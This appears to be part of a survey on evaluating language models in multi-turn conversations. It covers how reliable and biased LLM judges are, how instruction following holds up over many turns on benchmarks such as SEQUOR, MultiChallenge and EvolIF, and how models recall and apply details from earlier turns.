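On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on both first and second turns. This became the standard argument for using LLM judges, because people agreed with each other slightly less often, 81% of the time on first turns and 82% on second turns. However, the 85% excludes ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the replies swapped places, which together made up more than a third of the votes. With those included, agreement was 66%, about the same as between people. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so GPT-4 was least dependable in close comparisons,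 where a judge matters most.

SuperCLUE's 0.80 is a correlation between the models' overall results from GPT-4 and from people, though it is often read as 80% agreement. GPT-4's scores could differ from people's on many individual questions and still put the models in much the same order. GPT-4 could also score every model ten points too high without changing the correlation.

For SC-Safety, the 77% is more informative than the 85% agreement within one point, because two graders choosing at random on a three-point scale would agree that closely 78% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, the judge and the people differed by two points, meaning one saw a serious risk where the other saw none. The check covered only one model's answers.

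Canaverde and colleagues tested judges on replies whose correct grade they knew in advance. For each of 500 combinations of constraint and task, they had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each write one reply that followed the constraint and one that broke it. The judges detected 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 84.9% to 91.1% of the compliant replies. GPT-oss-120B, the judge they chose for the main experiments, accepted 88.3%.

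A model that followed every constraint would therefore score about 88%, not 100%. With three constraints at once, it would pass only 69% of turns if the judge's mistakes were independent. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers checked only some of the replies by hand, and some replies counted as compliant may have broken their constraint. A steady error lowers scores but can't make them decline from the first turn to the fiftieth. The judge could cause a decline if it became stricter with later replies, and the check can't rule this out because it used only single-turn answers.

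In MultiChallenge, judges agreed with people 93% of the time when they answered a prepared question about the last reply, such as the one about nuts, but 36% of the time when they had to read the conversation and decide for themselves. Guessing would do better than 36% on most pass-or-fail tasks, so the judges probably kept making the same mistake. They may have lost track of the allergy, as the tested models had.

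When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, acting as the judge, the two turns of an MT-Bench conversation in separate prompts, it sometimes misidentified which earlier reply the user meant. Showing it the whole conversation at once greatly reduced the problem. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the two appear to conflict, because a judge needs the history unless someone has already worked out what matters in it and put that into the question.

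Even prepared questions sometimes have to be revised. Gupta and Siegel (2026) revised 54 tasks, including some where several different replies could reasonably have passed. Their *MultiChallenge Update* also announced in March that a new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had raised agreement with people by more than five points.

### Known biases

The order of the answers can influence an LLM judge's verdict. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of similar answers with GPT-3.5 and had judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1 did so for only 23.8%, usually because Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first. This was a severe test, since people might also struggle to choose between such similar answers. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

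An answer's length also affects how models judge it. The same researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Wrong answers can also mislead a judge. GPT-4 accepted incorrect answers in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, including some it could solve when asked separately. This fell to 6 when it was asked to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given an answer it had produced independently as a reference. A conversation history full of confident mistakes may mislead a judge in the same way.

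Evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models. Ye and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.4 percentage points for models from the judge's own family, which could easily be chance. Their judges answered narrow questions, which depend less on taste than choosing the better of two essays does. Narrow questions may also limit bias in MultiChallenge, where the judge is now a Gemini model and another Gemini model led the ranking in March 2026.

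### Judges on longer conversations

Most of these checks used short conversations or single replies. Hy-MultiTurn is an exception. Its three judges, all language models, agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.835 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). One judge was three to four points more lenient than the others, but the ranking of models hardly changed. The agreement is good evidence that the criteria were clear, but weaker evidence that the verdicts were right, because three language models can make the same mistake.

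Agreement seems lower when the judge has to assess a whole dialogue. *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of long-term emotional support, compared an LLM judge's grades with people's on two versions of a model. Kappa was above 0.6 for factual questions and summaries, but 0.57 for one version's dialogues and 0.19 for the other's. In the second case, the judge and people still gave identical grades to 86.7% of the dialogues. Kappa was low because it discounts agreement expected by chance, which was high because people gave nearly all the dialogues high grades. With only 30 dialogues, the study can't show whether the judge would recognise a bad one.

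Huang and colleagues had better results with real conversations. Their judge chose the same winner as one of the researchers in 74 of 80 quality comparisons, although one person's opinion is a limited standard.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models acting as judges can identify what went wrong in a conversation. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which has a single planted flaw, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an instruction. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 21 models tested. The weakest judges labelled far too many flaws "evasion", regardless of their actual type.

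GPT-5.5 wrote and checked these conversations and came second as a judge. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. They call this self-preference, but one model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a judge couldn't gain by preferring its own writing. A more likely explanation is that a model is better at recognising flaws that match its own idea of a flaw.

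Rewriting the prompt did little to help a weak judge, as Opus 4.7 with any of four rewritten prompts was still less accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, with the original. The judges' ranking also changed noticeably when they scored each conversation separately instead of comparing two, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings. A judge that is good at choosing between conversations may therefore be less good at grading one on its own, so testers need to check it on the kind of judgement they need.

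Long replies also make scoring harder. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared LLM judges with experts on research reports and other long documents, and found a clear gap in reliability between the two.

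## Following instructions over many turns

A user who asks for short replies at the start of a conversation usually expects them to stay short. Users also add requests, change their minds and go back to earlier drafts, so following instructions over many turns involves several different demands. In this example, a volunteer writes a cycling club's newsletter with a model's help:

| Demand | What the volunteer asks | A typical failure |
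|---|---|---|
| Keep an old instruction | "Never use exclamation marks," in the first message | The tenth reply has an exclamation mark |
| Add a new instruction | "Use British spelling as well" | The spelling changes, but exclamation marks return |
| Replace an instruction | "Make each item 200 words instead of 100" | The next item has 100 words |
| Revise an earlier text | "Give the race report a livelier opening," after the model has removed a rider's surname | The surname comes back |

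A model can break an instruction that still applies or keep following one that the user has cancelled. Yang (2026) points out in *When Instructions Change* that a test can't detect obedience to a cancelled instruction if it checks only the instructions that still apply. Even a test that checks for it can be inconclusive. If the user raises a limit from 500 words to 800, a 400-word reply satisfies both limits, so it doesn't show which one the model followed.

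### One instruction for 50 turns

SEQUOR, which Canaverde and colleagues published in May 2026, tests how long models keep following instructions taken from real chats. The researchers started with a million conversations between people and chat models from April to August 2023. A language model extracted constraints from the users' messages, and three LLM judges helped filter them by trying each one on sets of 100 tasks. A constraint was kept only if, on at least 70% of the tasks, it made sense, models did not already meet it by default, and the judges agreed on whether a reply had met it.

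After filtering, 1,446 constraints remained, including "Talk in 3rd person" and "Don't use any pronouns". Real people typed them, but the filter removed the most ordinary requests, such as answering in proper English, because models do that anyway. The scores therefore measure how well models keep following fairly unusual instructions.

Each of 200 invented users asks 50 questions about their day's activities, and no question depends on an earlier answer. The tested model continues from its own replies. Constraints arrive according to one of five regimes. Two of the regimes are each run with gaps of five turns and of ten, which makes seven versions of each conversation and 1,400 conversations in total. A turn counts as a success only if the reply satisfies every constraint in force.

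The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth. For Replace and Add, it gives the results with ten-turn gaps.

| Regime | What the user does | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gives one constraint at the start | 26.1 | 10.5 | 54.5 |
| Tuples | Gives three constraints at the start | 37.5 | 24.4 | 62.0 |
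| Replace | Gives one constraint and keeps replacing it | 22.7 | 11.5 | 44.5 |
| Add | Gives one constraint, then adds two more, one at a time | 65.4 | 40.0 | 93.5 |
| Everything | Adds or replaces up to three constraints at random intervals | 27.2 | 9.0 | 48.0 |

The headline averages are 26 points for one constraint, 38 for three at once and 63 for three added one by one. (The 63 appears to cover both gap lengths, which is why it differs from the table.)

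The paper's abstract reports a drop of more than 11% for one constraint, much smaller than the 26% average across all 11 models. The abstract probably describes the best model, since its figures of 11%, 40% and 9% are close to the losses of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which ranked first overall. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and its introduction puts the 38% average for three constraints next to the best model's figures.

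Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. They did not test the developers' strongest models, whose scores may fall less. A model whose score falls only slightly may still not score high. GLM-4.7-Flash lost only 4.5 points with one constraint, less than Gemini did, but only Gemini and the largest Qwen3 model stayed above 70% throughout in the Everything regime.

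Some of the 63-point fall is built into the Add regime, because the conversation starts with one constraint and ends with three, which gives a reply more ways to fail. The judge's mistakes also contribute, since they add up over three constraints. Gemma 3 4B fell 93.5 points, so it passed at least 93.5% of first turns. This suggests that the judge probably accepts about that share of compliant replies or more, rather than the 88% in the researchers' own check. At a rate of 93.5%, the judge's mistakes could account for roughly 12 points of the 63-point fall.

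Comparing Add with Tuples is fairer once both have three constraints. From the turn when the third constraint arrived, average accuracy was lower in Add than in Tuples, so models seem to follow three instructions less accurately when they come one at a time.

### Replacing an instruction

When the user in SEQUOR replaced a constraint, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't prevent models from following a new instruction. But accuracy then tended to fall faster than it had at the start. By turn 50, nine turns after the last replacement, it was 23 points below the first turn, compared with a 26-point drop when a constraint stayed in force for the whole conversation.

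This kind of replacement is easy because the user announces it with phrases such as "Forget all constraints provided earlier." People are often less clear. The judge also checks only the new constraint, so a model that kept following the old one would lose marks only if the two conflicted.

Yang trained three Qwen3 models to begin their reasoning by listing which instructions still apply and which the user has replaced or cancelled. Over the first 30 turns of SEQUOR's Tuples regime, the original models lost between 16 and 33 points, while the trained ones lost at most 3. A first-turn score is a poor guide to performance in later turns. The original Qwen3-32B started highest of the three untrained models, at 73.5%, and ended lowest.

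The decline is therefore avoidable, at least for models of this size. However, Yang's training conversations were a lot like SEQUOR's, with users often adding, replacing and withdrawing constraints. The 32B model improved less on MultiChallenge, which has no withdrawn constraints, going from 44.2% to 50.9%.

### System messages and other languages

SysBench, a test from 2024, measures whether models follow instructions in the system message over five turns. For example, the system message might tell a shop's assistant never to reveal internal prices. SysBench's strictest measure counts only the correct turns before the first mistake, so a model that fails only turn 3 gets credit for two of the five turns.

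The original SysBench results are now dated, but Yang ran the benchmark on three Qwen3 models released in 2025. Qwen3-32B met 86.2% of individual constraints and met all of them in 73.7% of turns, but scored only 50.4% on the strictest measure. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three, got 70.5% of first turns fully correct but only 52.3% of fifth turns. So putting an instruction in the system message doesn't stop a model from breaking it later, though the questions in later turns may also have been harder.

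Multi-IF, also from 2024, extends IFEval to three turns and eight languages. IFEval is a single-turn test with constraints that a program can check. In the Multi-IF paper, the best model's score fell from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third. This is also a historical result, and it doesn't measure forgetting alone, because the instructions become more complex as the conversation goes on.

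There is little more recent evidence on differences between languages. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) compares six models on MultiChallenge in English and Russian. T-Pro-2.0 scored 37.0% in English and 31.9% in Russian, while Qwen3-235B scored 2.6 points higher in Russian than in English. If the Russian version has 273 conversations, like the original, a score near 37% has a margin of error of almost six points either way, so gaps of this size could be partly due to chance.

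### Revising earlier work

Two of MultiChallenge's four categories directly test the demands in the newsletter example. Instruction retention tests whether the model keeps following an earlier instruction, and version editing tests whether it can revise an earlier text. The other two test whether the model uses what the user has told it and stays consistent with what it has said.

| Category | Conversations | Example from Sirdeshmukh and colleagues |
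|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | The organiser of a children's film festival rules out films rated 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films |
| Version editing | 41 | A user has changed a schedule several times and refers back to the plan before a workshop's end time moved |
| Inference memory | 113 | The dessert recipes for a girlfriend with a nut allergy |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The model has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to Wi-Fi, and the user later suggests that only choosing a book remains |

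All six models tested at the benchmark's launch in January 2025 scored below 50%, partly because the researchers had filtered out conversations that most of the models passed. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.67%, followed by GPT-5.1 Thinking with 63.41%. Gupta and Siegel wondered whether about 66% might be a soft ceiling for existing methods.

The Scale Labs leaderboard now has GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70% and Muse Spark at 75.52%. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

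In the March results, models had improved most at inference memory and instruction retention. Version editing was the hardest category, with a best score of 57.5% and an average of about 38.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.96% on inference memory. There were only 41 version-editing conversations, so the 57.5% has a margin of error of about 15 points, but the gap between the two categories is still unlikely to be due to chance.

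The new overall scores don't show how much models have improved at version editing. If every conversation counts equally, a model could fail all 41 version-editing tasks and still score 85%.

Version editing is hard because the user changes one thing and expects the rest to stay as it was. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested something similar with tasks that have a definite answer. They took existing single-turn problems and invented an earlier version of each request, which the user then corrects. For example, a user who wants a restaurant in Brooklyn first asks for one in New York. By the last turn, the user wants exactly what the original problem specified, so the original grading program still works.

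In the main experiment, the user supplies a missing detail twice, changes a detail twice and moves to a related task twice. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of the maths problems when each came in one message and 80.5% after these six changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 98.0% to 82.0%.

The effect was less consistent on other tasks. When the models had to fix real software, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 86% to 84% and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%, but GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero. GPT 5.1 kept reaching a limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly while searching through files, so that score isn't good evidence that it lost track of the request.

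These losses are compatible with SEQUOR, where models recovered after a replacement, because the tasks differ. In SEQUOR, the user cancels everything and starts again with a new rule about form. In the experiments by Tack and colleagues, the model has to update one detail, keep the others and work out a new answer, which seems to be much harder than starting afresh.

### Until the user gives up

Most multi-turn tests have a fixed length. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a test in which each of 150 conversations continues until a simulated user runs out of patience. At each turn, a program decides whether the user stays on the topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and which constraints to add, change or remove. A language model then writes the user's message in a particular person's style.

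A failed turn costs one point of patience, and a successful turn restores it to the maximum of three. The user therefore gives up after three failures in a row. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | MiniMax-M2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns before the user gave up | 19.3 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| Turns with every constraint met | 14.1 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
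| Longest run of such turns | 8.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Recovery (%) | 29.1 | 27.5 | 24.3 | 19.1 |
| Stability (%) | 66.4 | 60.8 | 54.5 | 39.4 |

Stability, the measure in the abstract of Jia and colleagues' July 2026 ACL paper, is the share of fully correct turns in each conversation, averaged over conversations. No model can reach 100%, because every finished conversation ends with three failures. The highest possible score for a conversation of N turns is (N − 3) ÷ N, or 85% for 20 turns. GPT-5's score of 66.4% therefore understates how often it followed instructions. If we exclude the three final failures, GPT-5 met every constraint in about 86% of its turns and Llama 4 Maverick in about 76%.

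Recovery is the share of failed turns that are immediately followed by a success. Jia and colleagues conclude from the low scores that all the models recover poorly, but the patience rule also lowers the scores. GPT-5 failed about five turns per conversation, and the last three of those could not lead to a recovery.

The lengths of the conversations indicate that GPT-5's failures come in clusters. It succeeded in 73% of its turns. If its failures had been independent, it would have taken about 68 turns on average to fail three times in a row, but it took 19. One possible cause is that a constraint the model can't meet stays in force for several turns. Another is that some conversations are harder than others.

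The patience setting strongly affects the scores. When the user gave up after a single failure, the models satisfied less than half as many constraints before the conversation ended, although the top three stayed in the same order. The researchers interpret the sharp drop in ongoing conversations around turn 4 as a sign of a limit on the complexity that models can handle, but part of that drop is automatic because no user can give up before turn 3.

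### Where the tests agree and disagree

In all the tests, models struggle to satisfy several constraints at once. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of 4 to 10 turns. On the tasks that a program grades, models passed 33.4% of those with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks overall.

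If a model had an independent 33.4% chance of meeting each constraint, it would pass only 11% of two-constraint tasks and 4% of three-constraint tasks. The actual pass rates fell less than that, perhaps because the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model could solve at least once in eight attempts, which would remove the hardest combinations.

Researchers also agree that models find exact rules about form harder to follow than instructions about tone. In ComplexIF, models met 37.5% of format constraints, such as putting a keyword at a particular position, but 90.6% of broader criteria, such as keeping a persona. In EvolIF, models met requests for a style or an emotion about 85% of the time, but averaged only 36% when they had to use certain words an exact number of times. On the word-count task, GPT-5 scored 91%, while four of the ten models scored about 11% or less. A multi-turn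 score therefore depends heavily on which constraints the testers chose.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In ComplexIF, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. But on an earlier leaderboard for the test by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without reasoning and 37.2% with maximum reasoning. A drop this large could come from a problem with the test run, so it is weak evidence that reasoning does harm.

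Studies disagree mainly about whether models get worse at following the same instruction as a conversation gets longer. SEQUOR found an average loss of 26 points with a single constraint. Xu and colleagues found no trend between 4 and 10 turns, and the models they tested met constraints from the opening message as often as those from just before the final reply.

Ten turns may be too few for a decline to appear. Qwen3-4B's fall over SysBench's five turns is evidence against this, but it is only one small model. The conversation histories also differ. In SEQUOR, models continue from their own replies, including any that broke the constraint. ComplexIF uses a fixed history written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so the history doesn't include a weaker model's own mistakes. The two tests also use different constraints, and a model that meets only a third of them from the start has less room to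 decline.

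## Understanding earlier turns and building on them

Besides following earlier instructions, a model has to understand the facts and references in earlier turns, and often has to build on text it has already written.

Suppose a teacher tells a model about a trip for 28 pupils and asks for three museums. The model lists three, and tickets for the second cost £6 each. Any of these messages might come next:

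| What the teacher writes | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| "Is the second one open on Mondays?" | Work out which museum "the second one" is |
| "How many pupils did I say were coming?" | Retrieve a detail |
| "What would tickets cost for all the pupils there?" | Combine 28 pupils with £6 to get £168 |
| "How do I unjam a stapler?" | Notice that the topic has changed |

These tests all measure comprehension. Generation tasks also require the model to continue, expand or rework earlier output. If the teacher asks for a letter to parents, then for a paragraph about lunch, then for a friendlier tone, the date and the price should stay the same in all three versions. A letter with the right tone still fails if it changes the price to £8.

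### The first detailed tests

In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) sorted what users do in logged conversations into four patterns and wrote 168 test conversations of about seven turns each. For three of the patterns, they also made a single-turn version of every question, for example by putting a document and the question about it in one message. The fourth pattern, follow-up questions, has no single-turn version because these questions depend on what the model has just said.

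The table gives average scores out of 10 for the 11 models in the January 2024 preprint:

| Pattern | What the user does | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Gives a rule or a set of labels that later replies must use | 7.58 | 5.77 |
| Expansion | Sets different tasks about the same document or topic | 7.95 | 7.04 |
| Refinement | Keeps adding requirements to an instruction | 6.73 | 6.24 |
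| Follow-up | Asks about the previous reply | – | 8.88 |

All 11 models averaged lower scores in conversation than on single messages, with drops from 0.33 points for GPT-4 to 2.08 for Llama 2 13B. Single-turn scores were a poor guide to conversation scores. Llama 2 13B scored higher than Vicuna-13B on single messages (7.55 to 7.10) but lower in conversation (5.47 to 6.45). The largest drop was in recollection, where half the test is keeping to a rule for ten turns, so part of the loss comes from failing to follow instructions rather than failing to understand.

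*ConsistentChat* (2025) repeated the comparison with models from 2024. Its three largest ready-made chat models, two versions of Qwen 2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, lost only 0.06 to 0.23 points, but the rerun left out recollection, and that omission makes their results look better. On expansion and refinement alone, the average loss was 0.7 points for the older models and 0.2 to 0.4 for these three, so the newer models seem to have improved, if the grading was equally strict.

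MT-Bench-101, also from 2024, divides conversation into finer abilities. Bai and colleagues arranged 13 tasks in three levels, from using the history to taking the initiative, and tested 21 models on 1,388 conversations. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Level | Tasks and average scores |
|---|---|
| Perceptivity | Recalling a detail 7.52; handling input that arrives after the instruction 6.37; resolving pronouns 8.26; changing topic 7.72; telling similar questions apart 8.24 |
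| Adaptability | Rewording 8.36; reformatting 8.44; correcting a mistake 7.98; keeping a correct answer 6.93; maths 3.61; other reasoning 4.84 |
| Interactivity | Asking for clarification 6.22; keeping the conversation going 5.52 |

The scores reported by Bai and colleagues barely support their conclusion that models are better at memory than at understanding, which they explain by calling understanding the deeper process. Models resolved pronouns better than they recalled details, and the average for understanding falls below the score for memory only because of the task where the user gives an instruction first and the input in a later turn. In one example of that task, the user asks for a polite version of each sentence that follows. When the user then sends "Tell me your name", the model apologises for being rude instead of rewriting the sentence.

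The low maths score says little about conversation, since the test has no single-turn version of the same problems.

### Longer conversations and newer models

Ye and colleagues built Hy-MultiTurn, which came out in July 2026, by reviewing failed conversations with a Chinese chatbot, finding six recurring kinds of mistake, and writing new conversations to test each one. A model's score is the weighted percentage of criteria it meets.

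| Dimension | Example | Best of 22 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | A user mentions cat hair on the couch, and over 40 turns later asks for flowers for the home | GPT-5.5, 71.2 | 19.2 |
| Precise execution | A recipe gains sesame oil but must keep ten ingredients, so cassia bark has to leave the list and the steps | GPT-5.4, 87.4 | 58.4 |
| Constraint synthesis | A monthly price goes from 99 to 79 to 129 and back to 99, and the annual price depends on it | Grok 4.5, 90.0 | 19.6 |
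| Object localization | The user wants care notes for some of ten plants, picked out by type, place and symptoms | Grok 4.5, 95.2 | 44.4 |
| Action suppression | A manager wants a list of medicine batches to quarantine, but none of the agreed triggers has occurred | Claude Opus 4.6, 64.8 | 49.8 |
| Reference resolution | "Does it still go that way?" refers to a kind of support ticket from a dozen turns earlier | Grok 4.5, 78.0 | 20.8 |

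In the pricing example, the user also changes the annual discount several times, ending with a multiplier of 0.85. The annual price should therefore be 99 × 12 × 0.85 = 1,009.80. A model that uses the abandoned price of 129 will get 1,315.80, which is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

Models have quite different weaknesses. Grok 4.5 had the top score on three dimensions but scored only 48.9 on constraint memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.6 on reference resolution but 53.8 on constraint synthesis. Action suppression was hard for every model. Reasoning before the reply raised the overall scores of five models by 7 to 14 points but changed their action-suppression scores by less than 3 points.

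Ye and colleagues chose the tasks partly for their difficulty, keeping 35 of 700 candidates for reference resolution, so the scores are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use. They rejected tasks with ambiguous references, but in one task they kept, the user asks "Does it still go that way?" just after introducing another kind of ticket, and a person might reasonably ask which ticket the user meant.

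The six mistakes seem to be common among real failures. A language model labelled 1,875 other conversations that a filter had picked out as likely to contain problems. It found a substantive problem in 1,354 of them, and 47.5% of those problems matched one of the six mistakes. Most of the rest were other kinds of problems, such as invented facts or failed tool calls.

*MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations averaging 33 turns, built from live text commentary on 120 basketball and ice hockey games. The user passes on the commentary in instalments, and the model has to reply at every turn. Some questions are about a single event, such as what happened at a given time. Others require the model to combine events, for instance by counting how often the lead changed. A third group mixes questions about the game with unrelated maths problems.

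Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, with 87.1 for retrieving events, 70.9 for reasoning about them and 66.7 for switching between tasks. Grok 3 scored 73.9 on retrieval but only 33.9 on reasoning. Finding one event is evidently easier than combining several, though tasks that combine events, such as counting lead changes, would be harder in a single message too.

### Length, distance and the number of turns

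A long conversation is also a long text, so a model may fail only because it has more to search. In MARS-Bench, most models got worse at answering questions about the first quarter of a game as the game went on. But with each later question, the history was longer and the first quarter was further back, so either could be the cause.

Kwan and colleagues separated the effect of conversation length from the effect of distance between a document and the questions about it. They added six unrelated turns either before the document or between the document and the questions, so the length stayed the same and only the distance changed. The four weaker models they tested averaged 6.59 with no extra turns, 6.45 with the turns before the document and 5.79 with the turns in between. For those models, distance did much more harm than length. GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the turns in between than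 with them before the document, so the effect was not universal even in 2024.

Yang and colleagues kept the content constant in another way, by giving models the same game records spread over 1, 10 or 20 turns. Accuracy generally fell as the number of turns rose, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's held steady. The length of the records can't explain the decline, so dividing them into turns must have made the task harder.

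### When earlier turns help

Earlier turns can contain information the model needs or content that misleads it. *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReTurn, a test that measures both effects. It uses video and audio clips instead of long texts. Each conversation has two or five turns, with a new clip at every turn, and the model continues from its own earlier replies.

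In half of the tasks, the user wants the model to answer the first question again, but about the newest clip. In the other half, the user asks a new question about an earlier clip.

Each task comes in two versions with the same question, target clip, correct answer and number of turns. The versions differ in whether another clip suggests a wrong answer. Suppose the first question is "What colour is the car?" and the car in the newest clip is red. The car in the first clip is also red in the easier version, Reconfirm, but blue in the harder version, Reground. Retrieve and Rebind are the corresponding pair for questions about an earlier clip.

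The table gives the median accuracy of 13 models on open-ended questions. In the single-turn version, the model gets the full question and the right clip in one message.

| Version | Target | What the other clip suggests | Single-turn (%) | Two turns (%) | Five turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | Earlier question, newest clip | The same answer | 94.9 | 92.5 | 79.5 |
| Reground | Earlier question, newest clip | A different answer | 94.9 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
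| Retrieve | New question, earlier clip | A weak alternative | 92.3 | 91.7 | 78.9 |
| Rebind | New question, earlier clip | A plausible wrong answer | 92.3 | 75.8 | 19.9 |

Across these tasks, the median score fell from 93.7% in one message to 72.3% in conversation. In five-turn conversations, a misleading clip lowered scores by 31 points in one pair and 59 in the other, with length held constant. Comparing the two-turn and five-turn columns is a less reliable way to measure the effect of length, because those tasks are not all built from the same questions.

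The size of the drop also depends on the grader. When Sun and colleagues regraded a sample with another judge and simpler rules, the estimated drop for one model, Qwen3-Omni, shrank from 17.3 points to 10.8.

Accuracy was higher in conversation than in a single message in 13 of the 104 comparisons the table summarises (13 models, four versions and two lengths). Eleven of these gains were in Reconfirm or Retrieve, where the history doesn't point strongly to a wrong answer. The largest gain was 2.4 points, for a model that ran on different software in the two forms. The others were all below 1.5 points, so chance could account for many of them.

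MT-Eval has clearer evidence that history can help. In one experiment, models had to classify a document after a series of turns that classified other documents. Correct labels in those turns raised Mixtral's accuracy from 88% for the document alone to 95%, and Vicuna-13B's from 75% to 81%. The models also treated incorrectly labeled turns as examples, so random labels lowered accuracy to 57% for Mixtral and 45% for Vicuna-13B.

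Bai and colleagues saw the same imitation in MT-Bench-101. Scores for handling late input rose from turn to turn when the dialogue history was fixed, but fell when one small model, ChatGLM3-6B, continued from its own replies.

Ye and colleagues tested the value of earlier replies in Hy-MultiTurn by keeping the user's messages and changing only the assistant's. These are the average scores of 17 models:

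| Dimension | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Constraint synthesis | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Action suppression | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

GPT-5.5's replies helped with constraint memory, probably because they turned passing remarks into explicit requirements. For example, a comment about cat hair became a need for pet-safe plants, which is easier to use 40 turns later. On constraint synthesis, deleting the model's replies worked as well as substituting GPT-5.5's, probably because models' own summaries contained prices and dates that the user later changed. The shorter input can't be the main reason, since GPT-5.5's replies brought the same improvement without removing anything. The experiment used one run and one judge, so small differences in the table mean little.

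### Finding a detail and applying it

A model that recommends lilies to a cat owner may have missed the remark about cat hair, or it may have found the remark but not connected it to the choice of flowers. On this task, Grok 4.5 took the cat into account and identified lilies as poisonous to cats. It still recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats, an error that a better search of the conversation wouldn't have fixed.

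One way to tell these failures apart is to ask the model for the detail directly. Sun and colleagues did this with Reground, where the model has to apply the first question to a new clip:

| Model | Could repeat the first question (%) | Answered it correctly for the new clip (%) | Answered correctly when the user repeated it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 99.8 | 84.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 96.8 | 81.8 | 95.2 |
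| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 92.6 |

Finding the question was a large part of the problem for MiniCPM-o 4.5. The two Qwen models could nearly always find it but still often failed to use it. Qwen3-Omni got 18.2% of these tasks wrong. It couldn't repeat the question in 3.2% of them, and it got about 5% wrong even in a single message. Even if those two groups didn't overlap, that leaves about 10% of tasks where the model could recall the question and answer it when asked directly, but failed in conversation. The same calculation gives about 12% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

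Another experiment used Rebind, where the question is about an earlier clip. The researchers replaced the newest clip with one that suggested a different wrong answer. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy hardly changed (52.6% to 51.7%), but the share of its replies that gave the answer suggested by the replacement clip rose from 0.1% to 36.5%. In those replies, the model answered the question about the newest clip instead of the earlier one.

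The models also lose some information about earlier clips. Three models correctly answered 67% to 86% of separate factual questions about an earlier clip, compared with 90% to 92% when they received the clip directly.

Studies of text conversations find the same gap between recall and use. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas from a brief over several turns. At the end, they could restate the brief with 97.3% accuracy, yet some of their ideas violated it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) calls this an integrity failure and warns that a test of recall alone would miss it.

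*StateWise* (2026) seems to point the other way. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to list the rules currently in force before each reply, its list was correct only 0.3% of the time. One missing or invented rule made the whole list wrong, so this is weaker evidence of lost information than it looks. Without the list, the same model followed 79% of the rules in force, so it must have picked up most of them. Writing the faulty list made its replies worse.

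A model's reasoning shows more directly whether it used earlier turns, though it can mention one relevant fact and miss another. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examined three MultiChallenge conversations that depend on something the user said earlier. Before training, the model failed all 24 attempts, even though it mentioned a relevant earlier fact in 18 of them. In a conversation about an exercise plan, every attempt allowed for the user's asthma, but none recalled that the user wanted to lose weight. After training, five of eight attempts at that conversation passed, the same five whose reasoning mentioned the weight loss.

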